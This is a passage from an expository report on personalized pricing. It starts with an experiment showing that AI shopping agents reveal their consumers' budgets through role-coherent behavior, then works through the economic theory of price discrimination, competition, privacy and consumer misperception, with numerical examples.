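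The buyer agent received one of two kinds of instruction. Some agents received a description of the consumer but no dollar figure. One description was of a graduate student on a very tight budget, to whom the researchers assigned a limit of $50. Another was of an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on equipment at home, with a limit of $500. The other agents received only a maximum budget and an order to keep it strictly confidential. The researchers ran each combination of six limits and two kinds of instruction 60 times, so the main experiment had 720 conversations.

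Alavi and Nozari also had an AI system edit the 360 conversations based on descriptions, deleting phrases that identified the consumer, such as her job, her hobbies and the equipment she owned. It kept the questions about features and the reactions to prices.

| Intended limit | Average estimate, description | Average estimate, description with identifying phrases removed | Average estimate, secret budget |
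|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The slope is the average change in the estimate for each $1 change in the intended limit. With a description, a limit $100 higher raised the estimate by about $100, compared with only $21 with a secret budget. Deleting the identifying phrases barely changed the results, so the estimates could not have depended on a stereotype triggered by the words "grad student".

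Alavi and Nozari call the explanation "role coherence," meaning that a language model told to act for a particular person shops in a way that fits that person. The student's agent asked whether moving from a $50 model to a $90 one made sense. The audiophile's agent asked about lossless sound and technical specifications, and didn't object to a $400 price. Neither agent broke an instruction or disclosed a secret. The consumer supplied the description to help the agent choose well, but when the agent uses it, it also shows what kind of buyer it represents. The researchers conclude that telling an agent to be discreet won't solve the problem, and propose changing how customers delegate their shopping.

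Some of the signal came from words about money. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions without terms such as "budget," "afford" or "expensive," the slope fell to 0.85. The student was now described only by her studies, shared apartment and bus rides, and her average estimate was $142, compared with the intended $50. The rewriting also left some hints about money in place. One agent still opened by asking for headphones that were "good quality and reasonably priced."

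Although the slope was 1.00, only 58% of the individual estimates fell within 25% of the intended limit. The average estimate was also above the limit for all six descriptions, so a store that charged it would have lost every type of customer. Without the prices mentioned in the conversation, the system still ranked the six types correctly but got the scale wrong, estimating the audiophile's limit at $1,390 on average. A real store could correct for this because it knows its own prices and can see which ones customers accept.

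The more serious limit is that no real customers took part. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a certain budget, so the experiment shows that one language model can recover the intended budget, but not whether actual graduate students would refuse to pay more than $50. When the team wrote three different descriptions of a $300 buyer, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480. The experiment can't settle which was wrong, because the researchers chose the $300 figure themselves.

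The comparison with secret budgets also needs some care, because those agents knew only the consumer's budget and so had less to reveal. A real customer might well give her agent both a description and a budget, which the experiment didn't test. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. Alavi and Nozari argue that any model trained on dialogue should show role coherence, but they didn't test another one.

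It is doubtful how far the result extends to people who type their own messages. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people chat with AI models and then had GPT-4o imitate each of them in the same task. On a 10-point scale for volunteering personal information, the imitations averaged 3.9 and the people averaged 2.5. The imitations were also much more likely to repeat details from their profiles, and they wrote more polished messages. A human shopper who writes "need headphones, whats good" gives a seller much less information. The artificial buyer is more realistic for delegated shopping, because a real buyer agent would also be a language model.

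The headphone experiment doesn't test beliefs either. Its descriptions of consumers cover jobs, hobbies and attitudes to spending, and none of the original six mentions politics or moral views.

### Predicting what real people would buy

Predictions about real people are much less impressive. In 40 survey questions, Toubia and colleagues showed participants a product at a randomly chosen price and asked whether they would buy it. The same data include most participants' politics, religion and attitudes to the environment, along with the results of long personality tests. This makes the data a good test of whether detailed knowledge of someone's beliefs is enough to predict their purchases.

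In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) gave four language models the full survey histories of 30 people and asked them to predict each person's answers for 20 products. The models were right 56% to 61% of the time. When asked again about two weeks later, the people gave the same answers 85% of the time, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

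The researchers then used a language model to search for the survey answers most useful for this task. It proposed six kinds of evidence, and they kept the two that improved predictions for a separate group of people: restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands. Both concern habits and tastes rather than politics or morality. With just seven survey answers on these two subjects, the smallest OpenAI model in the study was right 62% to 63% of the time, better than it had done with the full history.

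Even those answers added little to what the product and its price already revealed. Deng and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases through a series of questions, on product features and each person's scores for restraint and brand taste. It was right 68.5% of the time. With the scores of randomly chosen other people instead, it was still right about 65% of the time, so using the customer's own scores improved accuracy by roughly three percentage points.

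These were hypothetical choices about everyday goods such as fruit juice and chicken wings, for which politics should hardly matter. Beliefs could be more useful for a water filter, a gun safe or an electric car. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* found that people simulated by language models were more ideologically consistent than real people, with a stronger link between being conservative and opposing regulation. If a store used a model with the same tendency, the model would overestimate how much a customer's politics affects her willingness to pay.

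### How accurate the signal has to be

Suppose half of a store's customers would pay at most $100 for a product, the other half would pay at most $150, and supplying it costs nothing. If the store charges everyone $100, it earns $100 per customer. If it charges $150, only half of them buy, and it earns an average of $75 per customer. The best single price is therefore $100.

Now suppose the store has a system that labels each customer "high" or "low" with the same accuracy, a, for both groups. Customers labeled "low" will all buy at $100. If the store charges customers labeled "high" $150, only the correctly labeled ones buy, so it earns an average of $150 × a from each customer with that label. This is more than the $100 it would be sure to earn by charging them $100 only if a is greater than two-thirds.

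| Accuracy of the label | Best price for "high" customers | Revenue per customer | Consumer surplus per customer | Customers who no longer buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100 | $100 | $25 | 0% |
| 70% | $150 | $102.50 | $7.50 | 15% |
| 80% | $150 | $110 | $5 | 10% |
| 90% | $150 | $117.50 | $2.50 | 5% |
| 100% | $150 | $125 | $0 | 0% |

At 80% accuracy, revenue rises from $100 to $110 per customer and consumer surplus falls from $25 to $5. Only customers who would pay $150 but are wrongly labelled "low" still have a surplus. One customer in ten would have bought at $100 but is wrongly labelled "high" and leaves. Because of these lost sales, the seller's gain of $10 per customer is smaller than the customers' loss of $20.

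How accurate the label must be depends on the difference between what the two groups would pay. If the keener half would pay only $110, the label would have to be right more than 10 times out of 11, because the store would be risking a $100 sale to gain an extra $10.

A label based on a belief has to pass through two uncertain steps. Let half of the customers believe that their tap water is unsafe. Of these believers, 70% would pay $150, as would 30% of the others. The system identifies the belief correctly 80% of the time, which is about as well as GPT-4o identified the party of Reddit users from many comments. Among customers it labels as believers, the share who would pay $150 is:

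0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

This is below two-thirds, so the store earns more by ignoring the label and charging everybody $100. It would have to identify the belief correctly about 92% of the time before charging some customers more raised revenue. Even if it knew what every customer believed, it would earn only $102.50 per customer. If the belief predicted spending better, with 90% of believers and 10% of others willing to pay $150, the original 80% accurate system would raise revenue to $105.50 per customer. In practice, a store would also have to check whether knowing the belief improves the predictions it can already make from purchase records.

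Conway and Boxell's card data show a similar gap between predicting people's views and predicting how they act on them. From purchases and some demographic data, their model placed donors on the correct side of social issues about 82% of the time. They then used it to rank people who hadn't donated by predicted agreement with a company's stance, and divided them into tenths. The second most aligned and second most opposed tenths were 59 percentage points apart in predicted agreement, but their changes in spending differed by only about 7 points. The difference between donors on opposite sides was 31 points, so if spending changed in proportion to predicted agreement, the two tenths would have differed by about 18 points. People who give money to a cause probably care about it more than others who hold the same opinion, and a seller can predict the opinion without knowing how much the customer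 would pay to act on it.

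## Who gains and who loses from personalized prices

A seller that can estimate what each customer would pay might leave customers better or worse off, depending on how much it knows, whether it has rivals and how customers react. We assume for now that customers judge correctly what a product is worth to them, so a shopper who would pay $200 for a water filter gets $200 of benefit from it, perhaps because her pipes contain lead.

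### A monopolist that knows everything

Under perfect price discrimination, where each customer pays the most she is willing to pay, a monopolist sells to everyone who values the filter above its cost, because every such sale adds to profit. Economists call this outcome efficient because nobody could gain without somebody else losing. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987), a survey of the theory, gives a short proof. The monopolist picks the quantity and payment that are best for itself, as long as the customer is no worse off than if she had walked away. This is efficient by definition, because it makes one party as well off as possible while holding the other's position fixed.

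The customer's fixed position in this case is a surplus of zero, so she might as well not have bought the filter.

Even an efficient monopolist may waste resources on finding out what people will pay. Varian treats haggling over refrigerators and aircraft as a remnant of perfect price discrimination, and points out that the cost of negotiating must be subtracted from any gain in efficiency. He also doubts that sellers can make take-it-or-leave-it offers credible, since a seller whose offer is refused usually does better by continuing to bargain. A customer who expects a second, lower offer can wait for it.

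### When group prices raise total surplus

Suppose the store knows only whether a customer distrusts her tap water, and can charge those who do a different price from those who don't. At a price of p dollars, 200 − p distrustful customers and 100 − p of the others buy a filter. Filters cost nothing to supply.

| Pricing | Distrustful customers | Other customers | Filters sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
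|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 125 buy at $75 | 25 buy at $75 | 150 | $11,250 | $8,125 |
| Group prices | 100 buy at $100 | 50 buy at $50 | 150 | $12,500 | $6,250 |

The store earns $1,250 more, but its customers lose $1,875, so total surplus falls by $625. Sales stay at 150, but 25 of the filters go to different people. The distrustful customers who drop out value a filter at $75 to $100, while the new buyers value it at $50 to $75. On average, each of these filters goes to someone who values it $25 less.

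Arthur Pigou proved in 1920 that this happens whenever demand curves are straight lines and both groups would buy at the uniform price. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, split the effect of group pricing into two parts:

change in total surplus = (uniform price − cost) × change in units sold − loss from misallocation

The misallocation loss comes from selling to people who value the product less than others who go without. It is never negative, so total surplus can rise only if the store sells more units. Richard Schmalensee developed this output condition in 1981, and Hal Varian proved a general version in 1985. Selling more units doesn't guarantee that surplus rises, because the misallocation loss could still outweigh the gain from the extra sales.

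Whether sales rise depends on the curvature of the demand curves. Sales tend to rise if few distrustful customers stop buying when their price goes up and many of the others start buying when theirs falls. Aguirre and colleagues show that, for a wide range of demand curves, total surplus can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise and then fall as a seller gains more freedom to charge different prices. In the last case, a limit on the price difference would produce more total surplus than either a ban on different prices or complete freedom.

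This assumes that both groups buy at the uniform price. If the other customers' demand were only 60 − p, the store's best uniform price would be $100, and only distrustful customers would buy. With group prices, the distrustful customers still pay $100, and 30 of the others buy at $30. The store gains $900, the new buyers gain $450 and nobody loses. Arguments about whether personalized pricing helps poorer customers often depend on which of these two situations is more common.

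*Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) gives a reason to expect losses in many ordinary markets. It covers groups whose demand curves are shifted or stretched versions of a single curve. If customers' valuations follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal or uniform, any additional information the seller gets about its customers lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus.

### Every outcome in the triangle

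Those results compare a uniform price with one way of grouping customers. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) examines what could happen under every possible grouping.

In a simple example, a seller has 18 customers for a filter that costs nothing to supply. Six customers value it at $50, six at $100 and six at $150. The most profitable uniform price is $100, at which 12 people buy. Profit is $1,200, or $66.67 when averaged over all 18 customers. The six who value the filter at $150 each get a surplus of $50, which averages $16.67 over all 18. If everyone got a filter, the total surplus would average $100 per customer.

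Three limits apply however the store groups these customers. Consumer surplus can't fall below zero, because customers can refuse to buy. Profit can't fall below $66.67, because the store can always ignore the groups and charge everybody $100. Consumer surplus and profit together can't exceed $100.

On a graph with consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis, these limits enclose a right-angled triangle. The top corner is perfect discrimination, with a profit of $100 and no consumer surplus. At the corner directly below, profit is $66.67 and consumer surplus is still zero. At the third corner, to the right, profit is $66.67 and consumer surplus is $33.33. A uniform price gives the point halfway along the bottom edge.

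Bergemann and colleagues proved that some grouping can produce every point in the triangle, including the one where customers' surplus doubles and the store earns no more than before. The following groups do this:

| Group | Value it at $50 | Value it at $100 | Value it at $150 | Revenue at $50 | Revenue at $100 | Revenue at $150 | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 12 people | 6 | 2 | 4 | $600 | $600 | $600 | $50 |
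| B, 3 people | 0 | 1 | 2 | $150 | $300 | $300 | $100 |
| C, 3 people | 0 | 3 | 0 | $150 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Group A has 12 of the 18 customers, and groups B and C have three each. No other price would earn the store more in any group. All 18 customers buy, and profit is still $1,200. In group A, two customers each pay $50 less than the filter is worth to them, and four each pay $100 less. In group B, two each pay $50 less. These savings total $600, an average of $33.33 per customer.

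Group A is built so that prices of $50, $100 and $150 all earn the same amount. Everybody in the group buys at $50, so half must be willing to pay $100 and a third must be willing to pay $150. This means half the members value the filter at $50, a sixth at $100 and a third at $150. The group includes all six $50 customers, so it has 12 people. Repeating the procedure with the remaining customers gives group B, and those left over form group C.

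Several prices earn the store the same amount, so the same groups can also produce the worst outcome for customers. If the store charges $150 in groups A and B and $100 in group C, it again earns $1,200, but only nine people buy and none of them has any surplus.

This risk disappears if one $150 customer moves out of group A and everyone outside it forms a single second group. The store now earns $550 from group A at $50, $500 at $100 and $450 at $150, so it strictly prefers $50. The second group has seven people, and its most profitable price is $100. Total profit is $1,250 and consumer surplus is $550, both higher than under the uniform price. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) also gives an example in which grouping customers benefits both sides.

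*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim in the 2015 article, that any outcome can be reproduced with just one group of customers per price. The counterexamples do not affect the triangle result.

### Who would choose the groups

A store has no reason to create groups A, B and C. To put exactly four of the six keenest customers in group A, it would have to know who they are, and then it could charge them $150. With full information it would earn $1,800 instead of $1,200.

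Someone other than the store would have to create the groups and control what the store learns. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that gives sellers information for free to benefit consumers, because regulators press it to or because doing so suits its long-term business. The maker of a shopping assistant could do the same by telling stores only which group a customer belongs to. But if the maker could sell the information, it would earn more by revealing as much as possible.

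Even a well-meaning company would face two difficulties. First, customers with the same valuation must pay different prices. Of the six customers who value the filter most, two are chosen at random to pay $100 while the other four pay $50. Each of the six would have a reason to pretend that she valued it at $50, since everybody with that valuation gets the low price. Second, the company would have to know the demand for each product. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, notes that regulators and platforms usually know, at most, the range of valuations. If they know only that nobody values the filter above $150, they can be sure only that average consumer surplus won't exceed about $55 (150 divided by e, or 2.718), whatever the demand and however the seller groups its customers.

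In practice, a store's groups would depend on whatever signals it happened to have. For the same 18 customers, it matters a great deal which ones it can recognize:

| Whom the store can recognize | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 for all | $1,200 | $300 | 12 |
| Only the $50 customers | $50 for them, $100 for the rest | $1,500 | $300 | 18 |
| Only the $150 customers | $150 for them, $50 or $100 for the rest | $1,500 | $300 or $0 | 18 or 12 |
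| Everybody | Each pays her own valuation | $1,800 | $0 | 18 |

A store that can pick out reluctant customers offers them a discount and keeps the same price for everyone else. If it can instead pick out the keenest customers, it charges them the most they would pay. It then earns the same whether it charges the others $50, which would give the middle group a surplus, or $100, which would shut out the customers with the lowest valuations. The store earns $1,500 whichever group it can pick out, so its profit can't be used to judge which case is better for customers. A signal such as "fears her tap water" is more likely to identify the keenest customers than the most reluctant ones.

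### Competing sellers

Competition can reverse the effect of personalized prices, as Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed with a model in 1988. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) starts from that model.

Suppose two stores sell different brands of filter, A and B, which cost nothing to supply, and 80 customers each want one. The biggest fan of brand A would pay $40 more for it than for B, the biggest fan of B would pay $40 more for B, and the others are spread evenly between them. If each store must set one price for everyone, both charge $40. Cutting the price by $1 would win a store about one more customer, worth roughly $40, but cost it $1 on each of the 40 customers it already has.

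With personalized prices, a store can offer a discount to its rival's customers without lowering the price for its own. If a customer prefers brand A by $15, store B is willing to cut her price to its cost of zero, so store A can charge her at most $15. Each customer pays the amount by which she prefers her favourite brand, which averages $20. Customers' bills and the stores' profits both fall by half.

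The stores can't easily avoid this. If personalizing is free and both stores choose their prices at the same time, each will personalize, because a store that can personalize can still charge everyone the same price. CCIA, a technology trade association, describes similar results for targeted coupons as a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, with shoppers benefiting from the bigger discounts.

Personalized prices don't benefit every customer if preferences are less evenly spread. Suppose twice as many customers as before are nearly indifferent between the brands, and the numbers fall steadily towards each extreme. A $1 price cut now wins about two customers, so competition pushes the uniform price down to $20. The personalized price for a given customer doesn't change, because it depends only on that customer's preference. Personalized prices average $13.33, still below the uniform price,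 but the quarter of customers who prefer one brand by more than $20 pay more than they would at the uniform price.

Rhodes and Zhou find the same division in a more general model with any number of sellers. Customers who regard their two favourite products as close substitutes gain from personalized prices, and those who strongly prefer one product lose. Prices based on beliefs can therefore hurt a customer who, on principle, will buy from only one company, because she has in effect no second choice and competition does little to protect her.

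Customers as a whole may also lose. Personalized prices leave each customer with the surplus she would get from buying her second choice at cost, whereas with a uniform price she gets her first choice but pays a markup. Rhodes and Zhou show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, personalized prices benefit customers on balance if everyone in the market would buy at the uniform price. If production costs are so high that many people would not buy, customers lose on balance.

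The reversal has two causes. First, when costs rise, stores with uniform prices typically absorb part of the increase, whereas competing stores with personalized prices pass it on in full to any customer who values at least two of the products above cost. Second, as costs rise, more customers value only one product above cost. The seller of that product has a monopoly over them and can take their whole surplus.

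Personalized pricing can raise profits and harm customers even when most people would buy at a uniform price. In one of Rhodes and Zhou's simulations of two sellers, it raised profits once a uniform price excluded about 11% of customers, and harmed customers once that share reached about 18%. For two other common distributions of preferences, the threshold for harming customers was 24% in one case and 29% in the other. Between the thresholds, sellers and customers both gained, because personalized prices brought in new buyers.

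CCIA argues that the favourable case fits groceries because nearly everyone buys them. That is true of food in general, but the model concerns a particular kind of product, such as oat milk or smoked salmon, and many shoppers look at the price of these and buy none. The market for water filters looks more like the unfavourable case, since many households don't have one.

New competitors could change the result over time. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, a new store with personalized pricing earns exactly what its product adds to total surplus, so the efficient number of stores enters. If entry continues until profits are zero, customers get all of the surplus and do better than under uniform pricing. But this argument relies on treating the number of stores as if it could be a fraction. If the market has room for only one store, that store is a monopolist and its customers may well prefer a uniform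 price.

### When only some sellers have the data

A large platform may know a great deal about its customers while competing small shops know almost nothing about theirs. In Rhodes and Zhou's model of this situation, sellers without data post uniform prices first. Sellers with data see those prices and then make personal offers.

When costs are low and most people buy, customers can be worse off if only some sellers personalize their prices than if all or none do. A seller with data can offer a slightly better deal to people who would be happier with a rival's product, so some customers end up with the wrong product and the industry as a whole earns more. When costs are very high, each seller is close to being a monopolist, and customers do worse the more sellers personalize.

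Rhodes and Zhou find the low-cost result in simulations with several common distributions of preferences, but it doesn't hold for the 80 evenly spread customers. If only store A can personalize, store B posts a price of $20 and keeps a quarter of the market. Customers pay $27.50 on average and lose another $2.50 from buying a brand they like less. The total of $30 is between the $20 they would pay if both stores personalized and the $40 they would pay if neither did.

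Rhodes and Zhou suggest that regulators might sometimes help customers by making a data-rich company share its data or by stopping it from personalizing prices. These remedies have very different consequences for privacy. If the data are records of what people have told a chatbot about their fears and politics, sharing them would spread the information that many customers would most like to keep private.

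The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) says that customers are less likely to benefit from personalized pricing as it becomes more sophisticated, and cites Rhodes and Zhou among its evidence. Their work supports this for markets where only some sellers have the data. But they also find that precise personalized prices leave customers better off when everyone buys and every seller is well informed.

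### Customers who hide or wait

Customers who know that a purchase or a remark will affect later prices may act differently to hide how much they are willing to pay, rather than simply accept or refuse each price. Bergemann and colleagues cite work on this incentive by Curtis Taylor (2004) and by Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian (2005).

A small example shows how much personalized prices can matter. Ten customers each need one filter cartridge this month and another next month. Six would pay up to $150 for each cartridge, the other four would pay up to $100, and supplying a cartridge costs the store nothing. If the store charges everyone $100 in both months, it earns $2,000.

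Suppose it tries to learn from purchases instead. It charges $150 in the first month, and the six keen customers buy, which identifies them. In the second month, it charges those six $150 again and offers the other four $100. It earns $900 and then $1,300, for a total of $2,200.

But a keen customer who expects this can skip the first month and look like one of the others. She loses nothing by waiting, since she gets no surplus at $150, and she gains $50 by paying $100 the next month. If all six wait, the store sells nothing in the first month and earns only $1,000 in total. To persuade them to buy at once, it has to leave each of them a surplus of at least $50, which means charging no more than $100. At that price, all ten customers buy and the store learns nothing about them. It earns $2,000 in total, the same as it would without keeping records.

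The store would therefore do better to promise not to use purchase histories, provided that customers believed it. Waiting is also wasteful, because each keen customer goes without a cartridge that was worth $150 to her and cost nothing to make, and the store gains nothing from her waiting.

Customers can protect themselves like this only if they know that prices are personalized. The FTC makes this point in its proposed statement, which lists private browsing, virtual private networks, switching retailers and not buying as possible responses. The first two would do little for someone who has told a chatbot why she wants a water filter. To hide her fear of contamination, she would have to ask about the taste of her tea instead, and she might then get a filter that doesn't remove lead. Hiding a belief from a seller that gives advice makes the advice worse, a problem that hiding browsing history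 doesn't cause.

### Customers who disclose on purpose

Customers may also gain by revealing information to some sellers and withholding it from others, as Nageeb Ali, Greg Lewis and Shoshana Vasserman analysed in 2023. According to Rhodes and Zhou's account, when customers can make a separate privacy choice for each competing seller, there is an equilibrium in which every customer does better than under uniform pricing. In this equilibrium, people with weak preferences disclose them to every seller, while people with strong preferences disclose them to all but their favourite.

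The two brands of filter show why this works. Suppose again that most customers are nearly indifferent and the uniform price is $20. Someone who prefers brand A by $30 reveals this to store B but not to store A. Store B responds by offering its filter at cost. Store A can guess from her silence that she strongly prefers its brand, but not by how much. If everyone who prefers A by more than $13.33 stays silent, store A's most profitable price for that group is $13.33, because a higher price would lose too many of them to store B. She pays $13.33 instead of the $30 she would pay if store A knew her preference. Customers with weaker preferences tell both stores and pay even less, so nobody pays as much as the uniform price.

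The arrangement requires the customer to control what each seller learns, and sellers need some way to check that her disclosures are true. Conversation makes that control difficult. A customer's favourite store is probably the one she talks to most, and it could infer how strongly she prefers it without asking. A platform that gave every seller the same profile would also prevent her from choosing what each one learns. A shopping agent that works for her could in principle send each store a different message.

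### Is it fair?

Adding up surplus treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Many people would accept a somewhat smaller total if more of it went to poorer customers. The most common defence of personalized pricing is that richer customers pay more while poorer ones get discounts.

A uniform price also favors some customers over others. In the example with 18 customers, the six who value the filter most pay $50 less than it is worth to them, and the six who value it least go without one. If those six are poor, a discount gets them clean water. By the usual measure they gain nothing, because the discounted price equals their valuation. But that valuation may be low only because they have little money, and someone concerned about public health would count six more households with filters as a benefit.

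The argument assumes that richer customers are charged more, but competition can prevent this. Rhodes and Zhou point out that a rich customer may value several rival products highly. Sellers then compete hard for her, and she pays less than the uniform price. Customers who strongly prefer one product pay more.

Prices based on beliefs are even less closely tied to income. Suppose two parents know that their old pipes contain lead. One could pay up to $200 for a filter and the other only $90. A store that knew only about their shared belief might charge both $150, and the poorer parent would go without. A wealthy customer who just wants nicer tea might get the filter for $40. Since everyone in this example judges the product correctly, the store is charging the parents more because they need the filter more.

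One could reply that the parent who pays $150 still gains $50, and that it is reasonable to charge people according to how much they benefit. That argument is harder to make when the price depends on a customer's moral beliefs. Someone who will pay $3 extra for fair-trade coffee wants the money to reach the growers. If a store learns about her principles and adds $3 to its own margin, she pays more than an indifferent customer for the same coffee, and the growers get none of the extra money.

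Pricing based on inferred beliefs can also treat groups unequally. The FTC warns that the data companies collect can reveal people's "religious and political views". Even if a store doesn't use these views directly, members of one religion or party can pay more on average because they tend to share a belief that predicts spending. Discounts for students or pensioners also treat groups differently, but they are public, and customers usually know what they have to prove to get one. With such discounts, a store can often help people on low incomes without learning anything about their beliefs.

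Measures of surplus don't include the loss of privacy. The store that recognized only the $50 customers raised its profit from $1,200 to $1,500 while consumer surplus stayed at $300. If it had to profile all 18 people to find those six, and they minded even slightly, customers as a group ended up worse off. The 12 who got no discount were profiled without benefiting from it. The store could compensate them out of its $300 gain, but the model doesn't require it to.

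Customers also lose the time and effort they spend avoiding high prices. A customer who faces a $50 surcharge would rationally spend up to $50 worth of effort to escape it, and unlike the surcharge, that effort benefits nobody. Escaping is easier for people with spare time and some technical knowledge, who can compare prices, use several accounts or set up an agent to shop for them. A tired parent who needs a filter tonight will probably pay the chatbot's price.

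## Personalized prices when the customer is mistaken

A customer who pays $150 for a filter that is worth $200 to her has made a good purchase. If her tap water is safe and the filter only improves her tea, the same purchase is a loss, although the two sales look identical to the store. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, allows for this by splitting willingness to pay into two parts:

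willingness to pay = true value to the customer + misperception

Misperception here means any mistake that changes what someone would pay. Two people who will each go to the gym once a month get the same benefit from a membership, but the one who expects to go every week will pay more for it. People can also be mistaken about the price. Bar-Gill gives the example of a credit card that is worth $60 to a customer and has a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee. The customer will pay late twice, so the card will cost her $100, but she takes it because she expects never to be late.

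A seller can set a personalized price without knowing how much of a customer's willingness to pay comes from a mistake. Purchase records reveal only the total she is willing to pay, which is all the seller needs. If a store charges her that full amount, she breaks even when she has judged the product correctly, but when she has overrated it, she loses the full amount of her overestimate.

### The filter example with mistaken customers

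Suppose, as before, that six of a store's 18 customers would pay $50 for a filter, six would pay $100 and six would pay $150. This time, the filter is really worth $50 to all of them, but 12 would pay more because they overrate the danger in their water. The table gives averages over all 18 customers.

| Cost of a filter | Pricing | Buyers | Store's profit | True consumer surplus | Total surplus |
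|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 for all | 12 | $66.67 | −$33.33 | $33.33 |
| $0 | Individual prices | 18 | $100 | −$50 | $50 |
| $60 | $150 for all | 6 | $30 | −$33.33 | −$3.33 |
| $60 | Individual prices | 12 | $43.33 | −$50 | −$6.67 |

If filters cost nothing to make and everyone knew the truth, the store would charge $50 and its customers would break even. The mistake therefore costs them an average of $33.33 each under a uniform price, and individual prices add another $16.67, so a ban on individual prices would remove only a third of the loss. The extra loss falls entirely on the six most frightened customers, who pay $150 instead of $100. Individual prices still raise total surplus, because six more people get a filter that is worth $50 to them and costs nothing to make.

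If a filter costs $60 to make, nobody should buy one, because it is worth only $50. The store's best uniform price is now $150, which only the most frightened customers pay. With individual prices, the store also sells to the middle group at $100, so twice as many people buy a filter.

Bar-Gill's general result is that personalized prices hurt customers more when they overrate a product, and that total surplus may rise or fall. The amount of waste depends on the mistakes of customers who are only just willing to pay what the product costs to supply. Suppose everyone overestimates their gym visits by half. A person who would get $1,000 of benefit overrates the membership by $500, and a person who would get $2,000 overrates it by $1,000. People who should join anyway then make the biggest mistakes. If memberships are cheap to supply, personalized prices take a lot of money from these customers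 but cause little waste. The opposite can happen if wealthier customers value the product more but can afford advice that corrects their mistakes.

Competition reduces what customers lose from this kind of mistake. If several stores sold the same $60 filter, they would push its price down to $60. The 12 customers who overrate it would each lose $10, an average of $6.67 over all 18, instead of $50. Customers would no longer pay a markup based on their fear, though the waste would be the same as under individual prices.

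When brands compete, a customer's personalized price also depends on what she is mistaken about. *Consumer Misperception in a Hotelling Model* (Bar-Gill, 2019) distinguishes overrating both sellers' products from misjudging one relative to the other. In the earlier example of two competing brands, each customer's personal price was the amount by which she preferred her favorite. An exaggerated fear of tap water makes both brands seem more valuable but leaves that difference, and so her price, unchanged. If she wrongly believes that only brand A removes lead, however, brand A can charge her for the imaginary advantage.

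### Customers who underrate a product

Personalized prices can help people who don't realize how much they need something. Suppose a filter costs $40 to supply and is worth $150 to everyone on a street with lead pipes. Half the residents know about the lead and would pay $150, while the rest don't know and would pay only $60. If the store has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $150, so the second group goes without. With individual prices, the store also sells to them at $60, and each gains $90 without anyone else paying more.

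The benefit is less certain if these customers would have bought at the uniform price. Suppose filters cost the seller nothing, are still worth $150 to everyone, and half the customers would pay up to $100 and half up to $60. The most profitable uniform price is $60. Personalized prices raise the first group's price to $100, which reduces their true gain from $90 to $50, and no additional customers buy.

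Bar-Gill suggests that people underrate health insurance because they underestimate their future medical costs. He expects overrating to be more common, since sellers have good reason to encourage it and to correct customers who underrate their products. Overrating has limits, because a rival may expose an exaggerated claim and customers don't have enough money to overspend on everything.

The incentive to correct customers also weakens the case for personalized prices on a street with lead pipes. A chatbot that knew about the lead could tell an unaware resident and then charge her $150. She would get the same protection as before but pay $90 more.

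### Customers who misjudge their own behavior

Customers can also be wrong about what they will do after they buy. Economists call people "sophisticated" if they predict their own behavior correctly and "naive" if they don't. Naivete-based discrimination means charging or treating people differently according to how naive they seem.

A seller can sometimes separate naive customers from sophisticated ones without any data about individuals. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) describes a casino whose visitors want to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After the first game, they will want to play ten more and will pay up to $5 for each. The casino offers two deals: $6 per game, or one free game with the option of ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor chooses the free game, expecting to stop there, and ends up paying $49.99. A sophisticated visitor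 knows that she would do the same, so she takes the $6 deal, which is too expensive to tempt her after the first game.

In the general model, the seller earns more from customers who are more naive. The seller knows how customers' tastes will change, and the customers either don't know this or think it doesn't apply to them. They also can't leave the contract after signing. A cartridge subscription with a free first month could work similarly on people who wrongly expect to cancel.

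A seller with data about individuals can go further. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a bank that charges for accounts and overdrafts, both of which cost it nothing to provide. Some customers overdraw $2 more than others at any given fee. This may be because they value the convenience, or because they mistime their payments and get no benefit from the extra borrowing. The table shows what happens if a quarter of customers are heavy users and the bank learns who they are.

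| Why heavy users overdraw more | Fee per dollar overdrawn, without data | Fee with data | Total surplus per customer, without data | Total surplus with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value it | $0.50 | $0 for everyone | $6.38 | $6.50 |
| By mistake | $0.50 | $2 for heavy users, $0 for others | $4.88 | $4.50 |

If heavy users value overdrafts, the bank can make overdrafts free and charge these customers more for the account itself. They pay more overall, but nobody avoids a useful overdraft because of a fee. If heavy users overdraw by mistake, they don't foresee it and won't pay extra for the account, so the bank can profit from the mistake only through the overdraft fee. Without data, it keeps the fee low because a high one would make the account less attractive to everybody. Once it knows who is naive, it raises their fee to $2, and the unexpected amount each of them pays rises from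 $1 to $4.

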